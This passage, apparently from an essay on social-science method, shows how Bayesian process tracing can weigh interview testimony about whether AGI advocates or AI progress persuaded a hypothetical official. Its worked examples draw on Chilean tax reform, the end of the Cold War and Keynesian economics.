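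Fairfield and Charman think locating disagreements this way is one of the best uses of the method, but they warn that the numbers are partly arbitrary and can make a guess look precise. Their analysis of the Chilean reform ran longer than the article in which Fairfield had covered it and three other cases. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett (2022) argues that the logic helps even researchers who prefer not to use numbers. For most interviews about AGI, it would probably be enough to write a sentence on how likely the answer would be under each rival explanation.

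More seriously, the calculation assumes that only one explanation is true. An advocate's paper could have given Reyes the argument, and progress could have convinced her that it was right. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the combination as a separate explanation and redoing the calculation. Suppose all four explanations start at 0.25 and, under the combination, her account has a probability of 0.7 and the email 0.5. The combination then ends up at 0.43, advocates alone at 0.37, and the other two at about 0.1 each. The earlier figure for advocates, 0.66, was so high partly because we had left out the combination.

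### Five people with one story

Suppose four of Reyes's colleagues also say that progress convinced her. If all five accounts were independent, we would multiply the odds by 1.6 five times, and the probability that progress convinced her would rise from one third to 0.84. But if the colleagues know only what Reyes told them, they would repeat her story whether or not it was true. Once we have heard it from her, their versions add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.44.

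Most groups of witnesses fall somewhere between these extremes. For each new witness, the researcher has to ask how much more likely the testimony is under one explanation than another, given what earlier witnesses have said. Chile's former president and a finance ministry official gave similar accounts of the tax reform, and Fairfield and Charman counted the two accounts as one piece of evidence because the government's members had surely discussed the reform among themselves. The two unnamed sources for TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting could both have been there, or one could be a colleague who heard about it afterwards.

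People who have never met can also depend on the same source. Fairfield and Charman imagine an informant who tells a researcher a story in December that a newspaper had printed in May. The informant may have read it there. Officials in ten countries have all read that ChatGPT made governments take AI seriously, so if ten officials say it had that effect on them, their statements should count as less than ten independent accounts. An official who describes an unusual route to the same belief is less likely to be repeating something from the press.

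### Statements against interest

Suppose Reyes instead names a campaigner as the person who persuaded her. Saying so would embarrass her, so the probability that she would say it might be only 0.2 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false. The ratio is 20, compared with 1.6 for her more respectable account. A statement against interest carries more weight because the speaker has little reason to make it unless it is true. If she didn't mention the campaigner, that would be weak evidence that he didn't matter, because she would probably keep quiet either way.

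The political scientist Elisabeth Wood interviewed South African business leaders about why they had come to accept democracy. They said they had come to see it as the only way to end the economic disruption from strikes and protests (Fairfield 2015). After apartheid, a business leader had good reason to say that he had acted out of conscience. Admitting that he had given in to pressure from strikers was less flattering, which makes it more believable.

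By the same reasoning, Fairfield and Charman may have given too much weight to what the Chilean president and the finance official said. The two described a clever government outmanoeuvring its opponents, as Fairfield and Charman acknowledge. But because Fairfield and Charman trusted the speakers, they judged this account ten times likelier under Fairfield's explanation than under either rival. A more sceptical reader might judge it two or three times likelier.

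### Jacobs's three obstacles

A researcher could weigh each statement correctly and still be unable to show that an idea caused a decision. In a chapter of Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015), Jacobs describes three obstacles.

Beliefs are hard to observe. Politicians say things they don't believe, and even candid people can mislead us because they adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. Suppose Reyes signed the order restricting chip exports only because the prime minister wanted it. After defending it for a year, she might come to believe the AGI argument and sincerely remember it as her reason for signing.

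Another obstacle is that much of an idea's influence occurs in a person's private thinking. Interest groups hold meetings and write letters when they bargain with ministers, but Reyes may leave no record of when she found an argument convincing.

The last obstacle, which Jacobs illustrates with Gorbachev, is that people's ideas and circumstances often lead them to the same choice. The same events can make an idea look more plausible and make acting on it more rewarding.

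### Gorbachev's new thinking

In his "new thinking," Gorbachev argued that security in the nuclear age had to be mutual and that interests all people share, such as peace, came before class interests. He would have praised these ideas in public even if economic weakness and Western military pressure had changed his policy instead, so his speeches are weak evidence that the ideas changed it (their likelihood ratio is close to one).

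For *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), Robert English drew on archives and nearly 400 interviews with Soviet intellectuals and policymakers. He traced the new thinking to the Thaw, the relaxation that followed Stalin's death in 1953, and concluded that Gorbachev's foreign policy came from an intellectual revolution. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth argued that economic pressure had mattered much more than scholars thought. English accused them of favouring material causes over ideas in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002).

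Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) replied in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* that they were less interested in where the ideas came from than in why sceptics accepted them. English himself had written that stressing economic necessity was Gorbachev's best way to win over opponents in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main committee. English is probably right about where the ideas came from, and Brooks and Wohlforth about why the rest of the leadership accepted them.

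The two sides also read the same testimony differently. English quoted an interview with General Makhmut Gareev to show that hardliners had an alternative to cutting back Soviet commitments. Brooks and Wohlforth pointed out that in the same interview Gareev wanted smaller armed forces, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and no more aircraft carriers, so his alternative was largely another version of cutting back. Dmitry Yazov, Gorbachev's defence minister, later said that there was no alternative, but English suspected that he had gone along for the sake of his career. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest three checks for such cases: what the subordinate thought before his appointment, what research he ordered before the policy changed, and how he argued for the change to others. All three checks would work for Reyes's aides.

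People close to Gorbachev didn't settle where his ideas came from either. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev stressed Gorbachev's meetings with foreign leaders and played down the Soviet research institutes. But Holloway notes in *Moving to Globalization* that Gorbachev's serious conversations with foreign leaders began only in 1983, which leaves open why he was already receptive to what they told him.

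Gorbachev (2021), in *Perestroika and New Thinking*, credits Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell, the anti-war movements of the 1950s and 1960s, and a commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Few leaders give campaigners so much credit, though by then he risked little by doing so, and the association with Einstein flatters him. In the same essay he writes that change was unavoidable and that military spending had in some years taken 25 to 30 percent of the economy. He therefore endorses both explanations, the campaigners' influence and the pressure of circumstances. Reyes might likewise credit both advocates and AI progress if someone asked her about them.

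A private remark is more useful. Matthew Evangelista's chapter in Bennett and Checkel quotes Gorbachev telling the Politburo in July 1986 that the methods the Soviet Union had used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, meaning military intervention, "now are no good, they will not work!" He said this more than two years before he told the United Nations that Eastern Europe should have freedom of choice, and before it was clear that his first economic reforms had failed. This suggests that he had turned against force before those reforms failed, but the economy had been in trouble for years, so economic pressure may still have been a cause.

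### Separating advocates from progress

Researchers who study AGI face the same difficulty, because AI systems improved quickly while advocates were issuing their warnings. Officials found the warnings more believable as new models came out, and they interpreted those models in light of the warnings. If Reyes became worried in 2023, either the new models or the warnings could explain it.

Jacobs's remedy is to look at evidence beyond the moment of decision, such as timing. Judith Goldstein found that American leaders after the Second World War kept cutting tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection, which suggests they really believed in free trade. If Reyes kept making the case for AGI during a year of disappointing models, she was probably not just reacting to the latest model.

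Researchers can also trace how information reached officials. Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese officials spent time at Western security institutes before China became more cooperative on arms control. This passed the hoop test, but Johnston still doubted that new ideas explained the change, because China mostly signed agreements that required few sacrifices and avoided those that would have constrained its forces. Similarly, an official who gives up part of her own budget for AGI research gives better evidence of her belief than one who praises the research in a speech.

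Career records can also be evidence of influence. Margaret Weir explained the spread of Keynesian economics, which favours government spending in a slump, partly by who got jobs in government. Keynesians entered the American government easily in the 1930s but never gained a secure position there. The British Treasury kept them out until the Second World War, but they stayed once admitted, and their ideas guided British policy for about thirty years. If a ministry's papers mentioned AGI only while a particular adviser worked there, he probably made a difference, unless the minister hired him because she already agreed with him.

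Institutions can preserve an idea after the people who believed in it have gone. In the late nineteenth century, American protectionists set up offices and procedures for setting tariffs, which Goldstein argues helped keep the policy in place for 60 years. Similarly, a government office for advanced AI may go on warning ministers about AGI long after its founders leave.

Jacobs also looks at what people fail to mention. The officials who designed Germany's public pensions in 1889 thought of them as insurance, and there is no record that they discussed the danger of later governments misusing the fund, though misuse had emptied it within thirty years. If Reyes's memos leave out the same things as one advocate's paper, such as how rivals might respond to a race, she may have taken more from the paper than she remembers.

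### What would she have believed anyway?

Reyes could know that a paper persuaded her without knowing what she would have thought otherwise. An objector might say that nobody can know, because history happened only once. Georgi Shakhnazarov, another of Gorbachev's advisers, suggested that if one of the old guard had become Soviet leader in 1985, reform might have followed the Chinese path and the Soviet Union might have survived. Holloway agrees that other courses were possible, but nobody can test what would have happened.

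This objection applies to every causal claim about a single person, including the claim that progress convinced Reyes. It rules out certainty, but we can still estimate probabilities. Brooks and Wohlforth similarly think that, because nearly everyone agrees ideas and economic decline were both necessary in the Soviet case, it is more useful to ask how likely other responses to the decline were.

One way to estimate what an official would have believed without a particular experience is to compare similar people, some of whom had it and some of whom didn't. Jacobs recounts how Andrew Bennett did this with Soviet and Russian military officers. The armed forces as a whole stood to gain turf and resources from interventions, but only some officers had fought in the failed war in Afghanistan. Within the military, those veterans were among the fiercest opponents of the later war in Chechnya.

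Suppose a campaigner briefs 20 of 40 officials in similar posts about AGI. A year later, 12 of the briefed officials and 9 of the others hold the strategic view. If the two groups were otherwise alike and the briefing put nobody off, about 9 of the 12 would have come to the view anyway. All 12 might honestly say that the briefing persuaded them, but there would be only about a one in four chance that any given one of them would not have held the view without it. With groups this small, the difference between 12 and 9 could also be due to chance.

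Real comparisons would be messier. People who accept a briefing, like the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed, may already be interested in AI. They may also talk to colleagues who weren't briefed, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were. An advantage of the Afghanistan comparison is that officers mostly didn't choose where the army sent them. Researchers could look for similar cases in AI policy, such as a snap election that cancelled a round of briefings.

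We can also look for people who held the view before the technical evidence arrived, as English did with the new thinkers. If Reyes wrote in 2017 that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, ChatGPT can't have given her the idea. But AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol by then, so earlier technical progress could still have influenced her. Ben Buchanan is a harder case, because he credits results from 2020 but some of his colleagues had written about the theory behind the chip policy in 2019. Early believers are also unusual, and what persuaded them may not be what persuaded the many officials who followed in 2023.

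How much an account should change our minds also depends on which belief it explains. An official can see from AI's progress that it is becoming powerful, but not whether to race, slow down or negotiate. Reyes would probably have taken AI seriously by the end of 2024 even if no advocate had ever written about it. Advocates are more likely to have affected how early she did so and what she thought her country should do about AI.
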